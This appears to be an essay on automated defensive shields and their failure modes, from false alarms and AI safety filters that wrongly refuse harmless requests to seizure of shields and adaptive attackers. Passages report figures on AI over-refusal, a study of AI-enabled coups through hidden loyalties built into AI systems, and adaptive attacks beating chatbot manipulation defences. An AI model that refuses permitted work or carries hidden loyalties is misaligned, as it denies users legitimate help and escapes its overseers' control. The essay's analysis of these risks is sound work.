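In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when a computer reported, with "high reliability", that the United States had launched a missile. Reports of several more followed. Petrov had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and he had no confirmation from radar, so he told his commanders that the alarm was false (Korducki 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellite warnings,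 according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

The Foresight Institute credits Petrov with preventing an all-out nuclear war. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces, thinks this gives Petrov too much credit. In a 2022 piece for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, he argued that at least three more levels of command would have assessed the alarm, and that Soviet forces were organized to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. At most, the General Staff would have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible. Petrov could not have stopped the alert from moving up the chain either, because it had already gone to the General Staff automatically, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*.

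If Podvig is right, the case illustrates the value of a slow system more than individual heroism. Soviet commanders could wait because they expected enough of their missiles to survive a first strike. A shield against a replicator may not be able to wait for proof of damage.

### When the machine works as told

Petrov's computer reported missiles that did not exist. In other cases the detector correctly finds what its owner described, but the description also covers innocent people.

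In 2015 The Intercept published slides about SKYNET, a program the NSA used to look for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. The program scored people by their travel and calling habits. It gave one of its highest scores to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work included interviewing militants. His travel and contacts resembled a courier's, so more accurate phone data might not have cleared him.

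In the slides, SKYNET had a false alarm rate of 0.18% at a setting that missed half of the known couriers. Among 55 million phone users, that rate would flag about 99,000 innocent people. A refined version reached 0.008%, which would still flag 4,400. The slides do not show whether anyone acted on a score alone.

Filters that stop people from using AI to build weapons raise the same problem, because a scientist developing a vaccine and a terrorist may ask about the same virus. In early 2025 Anthropic described filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which cut the success rate of attempts to get around its model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests but refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A version published in January 2026 refused about 0.05%. On 100 million harmless requests a day, that would cut wrongful refusals from 380,000 to 50,000.

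An average error rate over all requests doesn't show which users the errors affect. Suppose one request in a thousand concerns infectious disease and all the false alarms fall on those requests. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% across all requests would then block half of the legitimate questions about infectious disease. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2025 that its filters sometimes caught harmless material, and offered biology and security customers a way to apply for an exemption.

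Security work is hard to separate from attack, because a defender who tests a network does much of what an intruder does. When OpenAI released a new coding model in February 2026, it warned that its detectors might mistake legitimate security work for misuse and pass the request to an older model. Users could regain access by verifying their identity. This helps professionals, but it does less for a student or volunteer who can't easily prove a legitimate purpose.

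FORTRESS, a 2025 benchmark from Scale AI, measured both kinds of error. Experts wrote 500 dangerous requests about subjects such as weapons and terrorism, and a harmless counterpart to each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 out of 100 for the risk in its answers to the dangerous requests and 21.8 for refusing the harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 for risk and 1.4 for wrongful refusals. Newer models have replaced these two models. A better model can reduce both errors at once, but its developer still has to decide how much of one error to accept in exchange for less of the other.

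### Why definitions widen

Suppose a shield estimates that an action is hostile with probability p. Let F be what it costs the operator to act against an innocent target, and L what it costs the operator to miss a real threat. Acting is worthwhile for the operator when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + L)

If F is $1 and L is $1,000, the operator will act on anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being hostile. After an attack gets through, public anger may raise L to $10,000, and the threshold then falls to 0.01%. F hardly changes, because the people the shield wrongly blocks are scattered and many never learn why they were blocked. The formula leaves out those people's losses unless they can make the operator pay.

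The database of terrorist material shared by technology companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which they founded in 2017, shows how such a list grows. At first it mostly covered groups on a United Nations sanctions list. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, the Forum began adding footage of such attacks, and in 2021 it announced that it would add attackers' manifestos. Each addition was reasonable, but historians and journalists also keep copies of manifestos, and a digital fingerprint identifies the file, not why someone has it.

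False alarms can add up as a shield gains rules. If each rule wrongly flags 0.001% of harmless actions, and different rules flag different actions, a hundred rules will together flag 0.1%. With a billion harmless actions a day, that is again a million false alarms.

### What the remedies cost

Most remedies for false alarms take time, and a delay does more harm the faster the threat doubles. Waiting a day to confirm an infection that doubles every three days lets it grow by about 26%. Waiting one minute to confirm the Slammer worm, which doubled every 8.5 seconds, would have let it grow more than a hundredfold.

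A shield can reduce false alarms by acting only when two detectors agree. If each wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, and their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless action only once in a million. That cuts a million false alarms a day to a thousand. But if each catches 90% of real threats, the pair catches only 81%. T cells also need a second signal before they first respond. The American missile-warning system uses satellites that sense a rocket's heat and radars that track the object, as a U.S. Senate publication explains. The radars cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon, so confirmation comes minutes after the first warning.

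This arrangement worked in November 1979, when somebody accidentally fed data simulating a massive Soviet attack into the warning computers. The satellites and radars showed nothing, and officers cancelled the alert. But the two signals are independent only if the equipment that carries them is too. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defence secretary to the president, traces three false warnings in two weeks to the same component. After the second, engineers changed the program to recognize a repeat, but the change did not immediately catch the third.

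**Graded and reversible responses.** During the 1979 alert, ten interceptor aircraft took off and the crews of about 1,000 missile silos went on alert, but all of them could stand down again. A shield could likewise slow a suspicious computer's connections before cutting it off, or isolate a file before deleting it. Slowing a replicator also leaves more time for slower checks. But the mild response has to be easy to undo in practice. CrowdStrike could reverse its instruction in about an hour, but that didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. Even a partial mobilization by a nuclear power might frighten its rival.

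**Staged rollout.** After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending rapid instructions to small groups of computers first and checking for problems before continuing. If it had first sent the faulty update to one in a thousand of the computers it eventually reached, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But if an update goes to 0.1%, 1% and 10% of computers, waiting an hour after each stage, the remaining 90% receive it three hours late. In that time, a worm spreading at Blaster's early speed would double 20 times, enough to grow from one infected computer to a million if it found that many to infect.

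In 2003 the Navy spent weeks testing the Microsoft patch that would have kept out the Welchia worm, because earlier patches had caused trouble. It was about to install the patch when the worm got in. A Navy captain said afterwards that it would have been better to push the patch out two days sooner. The Navy could have tested faster, or in parallel on a few live machines, but an organization that skips testing will eventually install a faulty update like CrowdStrike's.

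A human veto is more useful after other checks have cut the alarms to a handful. If people reviewed each of a million daily alarms for one minute, the work would take about 2,100 people on eight-hour shifts. With one real threat a day, each reviewer would meet one roughly every nine years, after dismissing more than a million false alarms, and few would still be paying attention.

People also defer to machines when they are short of time. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-seeking missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that the computer's definition of such missiles was much too broad for the weapons Iraq had. Petrov also had only a few minutes, but he had been taught what a real attack should look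 like and knew that his system had flaws.

**Appeal and compensation** do not slow a shield down if they come after it has acted. YouTube's copyright filter made 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them and won about 60% of the disputes, so more than two million claims were wrong, plus an unknown number that went undisputed.

Having to pay compensation would make operators count some of the harm to others, raising F in the formula. CrowdStrike's customers had little prospect of compensation. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20% of the losses, and the Society of Actuaries noted that customers might recover only a small part of the rest from CrowdStrike. But compensation cannot undo a death, and a company facing unlimited liability might refuse to run a shield.

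Expiry dates keep a shield's list of rules from growing forever. If operators add 50 rules a year and each expires after two years unless somebody renews it, the list will settle at about 100. Renewal also forces someone to look at how many innocent targets a rule has hit. Welchia's author gave it an expiry date too, programming it to delete itself once the year reached 2004. But a threat may outlast the rule against it. Blaster was still trying to infect computers from tens of thousands of networks a year after it appeared, so a defender who had let the rule lapse after 12 months would have needed it again immediately.

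## Who controls a shield, and how it could be seized or turned into a weapon

A shield that never raised a false alarm could still attack innocent people if its owner, or someone who had taken it over, ordered it to. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro thought that the misuse of a defence could be a greater danger than the threat it was meant to stop. Their example was defence against asteroids, where at least the risk of an impact is easy to estimate.

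### Steering asteroids

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, put the chance that a civilization-wrecking asteroid would hit Earth in the next century at about one in 5,000. An object 1.5 kilometres wide would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT and probably kill more than a billion people. To push one away, engineers would set off a series of nuclear explosions above its surface, checking its path after each. Anyone able to do that could also push a harmless asteroid towards Earth. Sagan and Ostro thought pushing one towards Earth would be harder than pushing one away, but not by orders of magnitude.

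One candidate was the asteroid 1991 OA. Explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer it into Earth in 2070, only a little more than the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. Among the hundred or so large asteroids known at the time, about one a century would pass close enough to use as a weapon. If astronomers found all 2,000 or so, one would pass close enough every five years.

Even a deflection system that stopped every natural impact would do more harm than good if the chance of someone using it to cause a comparable disaster exceeded one in 500,000 a year. Nobody can measure a probability that small, but Sagan and Ostro had little confidence that the risk would be below that threshold in the century of Hitler and Stalin. They thought it unrealistic to rely on the United Nations to hold the technology, or on several countries to hold one another in check. They advised astronomers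 to start searching for asteroids right away, and governments to build a deflection system only if the search found an asteroid on a collision course, since there would probably be decades of warning. There might be only a few months' warning of a comet from the outer solar system, but they thought a defence against those was unaffordable anyway.

The search for large asteroids has gone well, which strengthens their advice. If astronomers have found 95% of these asteroids and none is heading for Earth, the remaining risk is a twentieth of what it was, and the break-even chance of misuse falls to one in ten million a year.

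*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an essay from the charity adviser Founders Pledge, argues that Sagan overstated the danger. (An SSSB is a small solar system body, such as an asteroid.) Making an asteroid hit Earth is harder than making it miss, because Earth fills only about one part in 3,600 of a disc as wide as the Moon's orbit, though gravity enlarges the target somewhat. The asteroid would also take months to arrive, and the victim might deflect it again. States with nuclear weapons would gain little from such a weapon, and terrorists could find cheaper ways to kill.

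This reply is convincing about governments that want to win wars, but less so about the people who worried Sagan and Ostro most, who might not care what they destroyed. It also depends on the technology spreading, because the victim could push the asteroid back only if it had its own deflection system.

NASA's DART mission tested a way to deflect asteroids without nuclear weapons. In September 2022 a spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by 33 minutes, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* reports. The collision changed Dimorphos's speed by about 2.7 millimetres a second, which would shift a lone asteroid of that size by roughly 2,500 kilometres in ten years, about 40% of Earth's radius. An asteroid 1.5 kilometres wide has about a thousand times the mass,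 so the same blow would move it only 2.5 kilometres. Collisions like DART's are therefore useful against asteroids that could destroy a city, but would be almost no help to someone trying to end civilization with a larger one. They are also hard to aim, because the push depends on how much debris flies off. Pictures taken in November 2026 show a crater almost as large as Dimorphos, which now tumbles chaotically, according to Business Today's *NASA's asteroid crash test left a crater*.

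Since 2014 two UN-endorsed international groups have shared the work of warning about asteroids and planning responses. When an asteroid called 2024 YR4 briefly seemed to have a 3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, astronomers in many countries published their measurements and soon ruled the impact out. That openness would make it difficult to steer a large asteroid towards Earth in secret. But neither group can order or forbid a deflection. The Outer Space Institute (2023), a research network based in Canada, prefers a non-nuclear mission with the cooperation of every spacefaring state. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes two views in the United States. One is that the country should act alone, and the other is that an international agency should coordinate, which raises the worry that sharing the technology would let others misuse it.

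### Interceptors and the fear of a first strike

Governments already argue about the same problem in missile defence. Nuclear deterrence depends on each country expecting that enough of its missiles would survive an attack to retaliate. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an enemy could destroy 90% of them by surprise. If the enemy also had a shield that could stop 30 warheads, it could block the entire retaliation, even though the shield would be of little use against all 300. The first country therefore has a reason to build more missiles and, in a crisis, to fire them before it loses them.

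This was the Soviet objection to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the space-based shield that President Reagan proposed in 1983 and that never became operational. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, talks on deep cuts in nuclear weapons collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine the programme to laboratories and Reagan refused. Reagan offered to share the finished shield, but Gorbachev doubted the offer because, he said, the Americans would not even share equipment for dairies.

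President Trump revived the idea in January 2025 with an order for a defence against missiles from any enemy, including Russia and China. The United States now has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prices legislation for Congress, estimated that the new system, Golden Dome, would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Most of that would pay for 7,800 armed satellites, which could engage only about ten missiles launched together, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The system needs so many because a missile's engines burn for three to five minutes, and most satellites would be too far away to reach it in that time. The CBO also said that even this system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag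 and a clear objective to succeed*.

The Pentagon's own plan is smaller, at $185 billion over ten years. *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes two stages. The first would connect existing equipment by 2028 to protect against a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The second would add newer technology by 2035, and companies competing to build the space interceptors are due to start flight tests in 2027. Senate appropriators have since cut the 2027 request from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion, according to the Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*, which argues for canceling the project.

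Protecting leaders is the least provocative part of the plan, because it preserves America's ability to retaliate without removing anyone else's. The interceptors in space are more provocative. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin jointly said in May 2026 that the plan threatened strategic stability, three months after the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals lapsed (Japan Today's *Xi and Putin unite to criticize U.S*). They also said that it made pre-emptive strikes more likely (the Diplomat News Network's *Russia, China Oppose Trump's Golden Dome Plan*). In August Russia's envoy in Geneva claimed that the system included offensive weapons (RIA Novosti's *Gatilov doubts the defensive character of the Golden Dome* (2026)).

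Russia and China have to plan for what the constellation could become, even though they have an interest in exaggerating the threat and ten intercepted missiles would hardly weaken Russia's arsenal. *Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Says No Dialogue With US on Strategic Stability* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports that in September the US Air Force secretary said the United States already had enough orbital weapons to protect its troops, and that Russia complained that nobody had notified it. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention missile defence.

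### Would a side-blind shield satisfy the other side?

Drexler's missile shield would fire at any mass launch, including one by its builder. Satellites that orbit over Siberia also pass over Montana, so only their software would determine whether they fired at American missiles.

Neutrality alone does not remove the advantage of striking first. Suppose a neutral shield can stop ten missiles, one country launches 400, and its victim has 30 left. The shield stops ten from each side, which is 2.5% of the attacker's missiles and a third of the victim's. Under Drexler's rule, the shield would ignore small groups of missiles and so let a small retaliation through, but an attacker could then launch in small groups too. Bombers and low-flying cruise missiles would avoid the shield. A neutral shield would remove the advantage only if it could stop nearly all of a large attack by any route.

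After every update, the other country would also have to trust that each satellite is running the software it inspected. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon has refused to brief even the CBO on Golden Dome's design, so Russian inspectors are unlikely to see it.

### How a shield changes hands

Passwords and background checks can't stop a shield's owner from using it for a new purpose, because the owner is entitled to give the orders. Only limits that someone else enforces can prevent this.

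An insider has some access to the shield and uses it without the owner's approval. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported to a US senator 12 cases over ten years in which staff had deliberately misused its surveillance systems, several of them to spy on partners or former partners. One employee looked up nine foreign women's phone numbers. These were petty abuses, and some were discovered only because the employee confessed. Requiring a second person's approval would stop most insiders, but not an owner who can choose both people.

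An intruder can get into a shield through whatever the shield trusts. Orion, a program from SolarWinds, monitors the machines on an organization's network and needs wide access to do it. In 2020 intruders hid a backdoor in Orion's updates before the company signed them as genuine, and about 18,000 customers downloaded them. The hidden code waited up to two weeks and checked for security software before contacting its makers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders went on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. They had a way into thousands of other networks and could have done much more damage.

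The victims had installed their updates, as security experts recommend, whereas Slammer had infected the machines of people who delayed. An active shield has to accept new rules quickly to keep up with new threats, so its update system is the most valuable thing an intruder could capture.

The uses of a shield can expand gradually without anyone acting in bad faith. Singapore introduced TraceTogether, a phone app and later a token that recorded who had been near whom, to trace Covid infections, and ministers said that it would be used for nothing else. After nearly 80% of residents had joined, the government admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain the data and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime. Each of those uses is easy to defend, but people had joined after being promised there would be none, and breaking that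 promise may make them less willing to join next time.

### Enforcement without anyone to refuse

People who carry out orders can also refuse them. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and sent the army in.

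Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. Even dictators now need soldiers, officials and workers, but a small group with sufficiently capable AI might not. They identified three dangers. Leaders might deploy AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Developers might build in loyalties that others cannot detect, and AI systems that design their successors could pass these on. A few people might have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's at weapons development, strategy or hacking.

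An automated shield could create all three. It would have authority to use force and act faster than anyone could object, and only a few specialists would understand it. An insider could capture it by building in a secret loyalty at the design stage, which inspecting who gives the orders would not reveal. Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI being able to replace large numbers of people. With a shield, AI may need to replace far fewer, because the shield would do the enforcement that plotters would otherwise need troops for.

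Davidson and colleagues want AI developers and governments to adopt rules against AI systems helping with coups, test systems for secret loyalties, and have several independent developers supply military AI. A machine that reliably refused illegal orders might be safer than soldiers, who often obey them. But someone must define which orders are illegal. Xu's superiors had to find another general when he refused, whereas a leader who can rewrite that definition can remove the refusal from every machine at once.

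### Who should hold the controls

| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One state | Deadlock between governments | Misuse by that state, and its rivals' fear of it |
| Treaty body | One member acting alone | Vetoes, withdrawal and capture of the body |
| Several keyholders | One person or group changing the rules | Collusion, and keys that are missing when needed |
| Competing providers | One takeover reaching everyone | Shared components and weak providers |
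| Court-authorized clean-up | Officials acting without a judge | Fast threats and computers abroad |

A treaty body has to survive the period before anyone trusts it. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own all dangerous nuclear plants. The plan failed because America would give up its bombs only once the controls worked, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Treaties also end, as the American-Russian nuclear arms treaty did in February 2026. Each side keeps its own missiles when a treaty limiting them lapses, but if a treaty governing a shared shield lapsed, whoever could physically reach the control room would have the shield.

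With several keyholders, the main choice is how many must agree. Suppose there are three, and each independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 5% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If all three must sign, the chance that corrupt holders can misuse the shield is one in 8,000, but the chance that too few holders can be reached to authorize its use is 14%. If any two are enough, both chances are about 0.7%.

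The Internet's address system works in a similar way. Three of seven trusted volunteers must attend a ceremony before technicians can use the key that authenticates it. In February 2020 a safe would not open, and the ceremony was held several days late. The delay did no harm because the organizers had planned months ahead. A shield could not wait days to stop a worm, so keyholders would have to approve its rules in advance and let it act without them. They would still be too slow to approve a new rule against a new threat.

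The SolarWinds case is some evidence in favour of having competing providers. The government's own system for spotting intrusions into federal networks missed the attack, and FireEye, a private security company, discovered it while investigating a theft of its own tools. But the case also shows how competition can fail, since thousands of organizations chose their defences separately and all chose Orion.

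A court has already authorized something close to an active shield. In early 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software and left web shells, small programs that let them return. Many server owners did not remove the shells. With a warrant from a court in Texas, the FBI connected to hundreds of infected American servers through the hackers' own web shells and deleted the shells. The FBI did not fix the flaws or search for other malware, and it tried to tell the owners afterwards.

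The second case involved PlugX, spying software with a version that copies itself through USB drives. Its operators had abandoned the Internet address that controlled it, and the French security company Sekoia took the address over for $7. Nearly 2.5 million other addresses contacted it within six months. Sekoia could have sent all those machines PlugX's built-in self-delete command, but it let each country's authorities decide for their own computers. The FBI tested the command, obtained nine warrants from August 2024 onwards and removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, the Justice Department announced in January 2025.

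This form of control leaves an unusually clear record, because a judge approved a particular command against a particular program for a limited time, and the public learned what the FBI had done. But the judge heard only the government's side, and the computers' owners could not object beforehand. Until the rules changed in December 2016, a judge could generally authorize searches only within one district. Now one warrant can cover infected computers across the country.

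The Exchange clean-up came about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the attacks. That is fast enough for web shells, which stay where hackers leave them, and for a worm that spreads only when people carry USB drives between computers. Against a worm as fast as Slammer, a court could help only by approving the response before the worm existed, so its order would have to describe a threat nobody had seen.

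## Adversaries that adapt to the defence

An order approved in advance has to describe the threat, and an attacker can change the threat until the description no longer fits. Living things have faced this problem for billions of years. Biologists call the result a Red Queen race, a contest in which each side must keep changing just to hold its position.

### Running to stay in place

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that people in her country must run as fast as they can to stay in place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the image in 1973. According to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, he used the lifespans of 25,000 groups of species in the fossil record to argue that extinction rates stay constant over very long periods. He later restated the finding in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, writing that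 the chance of dying out differs between kinds of organism but stays about the same over time within each kind.

If a group of animals loses half its species every five million years, whatever their age, a species that has lasted 50 million years still has a 50% chance of disappearing in the next five million. Van Valen explained this constant risk by proposing that a species never gets ahead for long, because its enemies and competitors evolve too. If he is right, a shield's long record of success is weak evidence that it will stop the next attacker.

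*Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) acknowledges that the fossil evidence is disputed. Critics add that many extinctions have physical causes, such as a changing climate. The evidence for the idea is stronger over shorter periods, especially for parasites and their hosts. Parasites adapt to whichever type of host is most common, so rare types escape, multiply and become the next target. In 2007 Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues revived water fleas and a bacterial parasite from layers of pond mud deposited in different years. On average, the parasites infected fleas from their own layer better than fleas from older or younger layers. The parasites had kept up with their hosts without getting better at infecting fleas in general.

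Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish this cycle from two other patterns. In an escalating race, both sides push the same trait further, as some newts have become more poisonous while the snakes that eat them have become more resistant. In a chase, the victim keeps evolving new traits and the enemy evolves to match. One pattern can also turn into another. When researchers kept a bacterium and a virus that infects it together in the laboratory, both escalated at first, but resistance became a growing burden on the bacteria, which eventually stopped adding to it and cycled between different kinds of resistance instead. In soil, where nutrients are scarce, the escalation never started. A shield that answers every new threat with another layer of defence will also reach the limit of its budget, and may have to drop old protections to pay for new ones.

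### Influenza

The influenza virus adapts to human antibodies, which recognize it mainly by two proteins on its surface, haemagglutinin and neuraminidase, the H and N in names such as H3N2. The virus copies its genes without proofreading and makes very roughly one mistake per copy. Most mistakes harm the virus or do nothing, but a few alter a surface protein so that existing antibodies bind less well. Viruses with those changes infect more people, and the changes accumulate over several years. Biologists call this antigenic drift.

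Antigenic shift is sudden. The influenza virus carries its genes on eight separate segments, so when two strains infect the same cell, their offspring can inherit any of 256 combinations. If a human strain picks up the haemagglutinin segment of a bird strain, most people have no useful antibodies against the result. This happened before the pandemics of 1957 and 1968.

Flu vaccines have to be updated as the virus drifts. The WHO picks the strains for the northern winter in February because manufacturers need about six months to make the doses, and the virus keeps changing in the meantime. In the winter of 2014 to 2015, a drifted form of H3N2 cut the vaccine's effectiveness in the United States to about 19%. In 2025, a branch of H3N2 called subclade K spread after the WHO had chosen the strains. Early British estimates that November still put the vaccine's effectiveness against hospital visits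 and admissions at 70 to 75% in children and 30 to 40% in adults, but these were made soon after vaccination, when protection is strongest.

Even a poorly matched defence can help a great deal against a threat that spreads slowly. Suppose each person with seasonal flu infects 1.3 others, and half the population has a vaccine that prevents 40% of infections. Each case then leads to 1.04 others, and the epidemic barely grows. Against a virus that spreads to three people from each case, the same vaccine and coverage would only reduce the figure to 2.4.

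### Organisms the immune system might not recognize

Flu escapes recognition a little at a time, but some scientists fear that people could build an organism that the immune system would largely fail to recognize from the start. Many of life's molecules are left- or right-handed, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse every such molecule. Immune defences depend on molecular shape, so many might not work against it.

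In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is not extraordinary. They also asked funders to make clear that they would not support such work. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself, but had stopped. According to McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the 300-page technical report behind the warning claims that such organisms could spread around the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. These claims are inferences from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria, since nobody has a mirror bacterium to test.

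Most of the dissent is about how early to act. *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), a release from JCVI, the genomics institute Craig Venter founded, puts the ability to make such bacteria at least a decade away. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, thought that was a reason not to restrict the research, and compared a ban to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime thirty years later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against stopping research on mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs and are a long way from a living cell. The scientists who issued the warning also wanted to protect most of that research, so the dispute is largely over which work comes too close to making a mirror cell.

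Policy on mirror life has so far consisted of recommendations, which do not bind laboratories. The researchers who issued the warning planned meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to examine their findings, and in 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. This is still a favourable case for Bill Joy's relinquishment, since the dangerous product is specific and years away, and some of the people best placed to make it have asked for the limit. A shield's task would be much harder, because it would have to recognize and destroy an organism that natural defences might miss.

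### An attacker with a copy of the shield

Viruses evolve without a plan, and a mutant meets a person's antibodies only by infecting that person. But a human attacker can get hold of a shield, or build a copy, and test designs against it in private. If a shield stops 99% of the threats an attacker might design, a single untested design has a 1% chance of success. With private testing, about 300 independent attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of finding one that gets through. The defender sees only the design that works, because the attacker doesn't release the others.

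Researchers have run something close to this experiment on machine-learning detectors, programs that learn from examples to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published methods for spotting images altered to fool a computer, and got past all ten by designing their attacks with the detector in mind. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues did the same to thirteen newer defences, although many of the designers had tried to allow for adaptive attackers. In 2025 a team including Carlini and Tramèr tested twelve defences meant to keep people from manipulating chatbots. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

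These tests favour the attacker, who often knows exactly how the defence works and can try as many times as necessary. A company that runs a detector on its own computers can limit attempts and close suspicious accounts. But a shield made of machines spread through the environment could not count an attacker's attempts, because anyone who captured a machine could study it in secret.

Drexler's laboratory contests between threats and shields would remove the weaknesses that are easy to find. They would work less well against a designer who doesn't take part, or who enters to learn what the shield stops and holds back a design that gets through. Even if the leading force limited attackers to what they could gather in secret, they may need very little material to test a design that exploits a blind spot.

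The shield Drexler hoped for would stop every physically possible threat, so it would never need to change. Engineers could not build it by checking every possible threat, because a threat defined by only 50 yes-or-no choices has about 10^15 variants. Checking them all at a million a second would take 36 years, and ten more choices would raise that to about 36,000 years. Engineers would instead need to find weaknesses that whole families of threats share.

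If a shield has to change after deployment, the attacker can adapt faster, because an attacker can alter one machine and let it multiply, while the defender has to update every machine already in place. Freitas's fleet for inspecting the world's cells would have 10^21 machines. A radio signal might reach them all quickly, but anyone who captured the transmitter could reprogram the whole shield.

### Whether more spending helps the defender

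Both sides will spend more as the stakes rise. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines which side benefits if attacker and defender increase their budgets in the same proportion. In its simplest example, a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as valuable as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk around the half-wall. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, apparently partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army took advantage of the gap.

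Software flaws follow the same pattern in their model. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find A of them, and the defender's is enough to find and fix D. If each side searches at random, the number that the attacker knows about and the defender has missed is on average

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The table uses this formula for a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws, equal effort | Usable flaws, attacker spends twice as much |
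|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first, more searching by both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Further searching helps the defender, who begins to run out of flaws to fix. Eventually, even an attacker with twice the budget gains nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the defender does better still if both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws.

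Missile defence is different. They consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles, where each interceptor destroys its target with probability P. If the attacker launches A missiles, the defender spreads D interceptors evenly among them, and every missile that gets through hits the ship, the expected number of hits is

A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping a missile. With ten missiles and ten interceptors, one missile gets through on average. With a thousand of each, a hundred get through. To keep the expected number of hits at one, a ship needs 10 interceptors against 10 missiles, 200 against 100 and 3,000 against 1,000. The defender's costs therefore rise faster than the attacker's.

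The difference is that a defender can in principle fix every flaw in a program, but cannot fill the sky with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this kind of saturation more plausible for swarms of defensive drones, because drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn. Defensive nanomachines that filled the air or the soil might be able to do the same.

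Both calculations leave out much of what makes replicators hard to stop. The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them constantly. If they add flaws as fast as others fix them, the defender never reaches the bottom of the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe also model a single round, in which neither side learns from the other, and they leave attacks with pathogens for later work. Pathogens might not follow the software pattern, since nobody can patch the weaknesses in human cells the way a company patches a program.

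### What the defender can do

Diversity works because an attack designed for one defence may fail against another, which is also why rare hosts escape parasites. How much it helps depends on the arrangement. If ten different shields each guard a tenth of the world, an attacker who beats one of them starts with a tenth of the territory. A threat that then spread freely would need only 3.3 doublings to cover the whole world, or ten days at three days per doubling, so the other nine shields have to stop it at their borders. If every threat has to pass all ten shields, the attacker must beat them all at once, which is far harder, but everyone gets false alarms from all ten.

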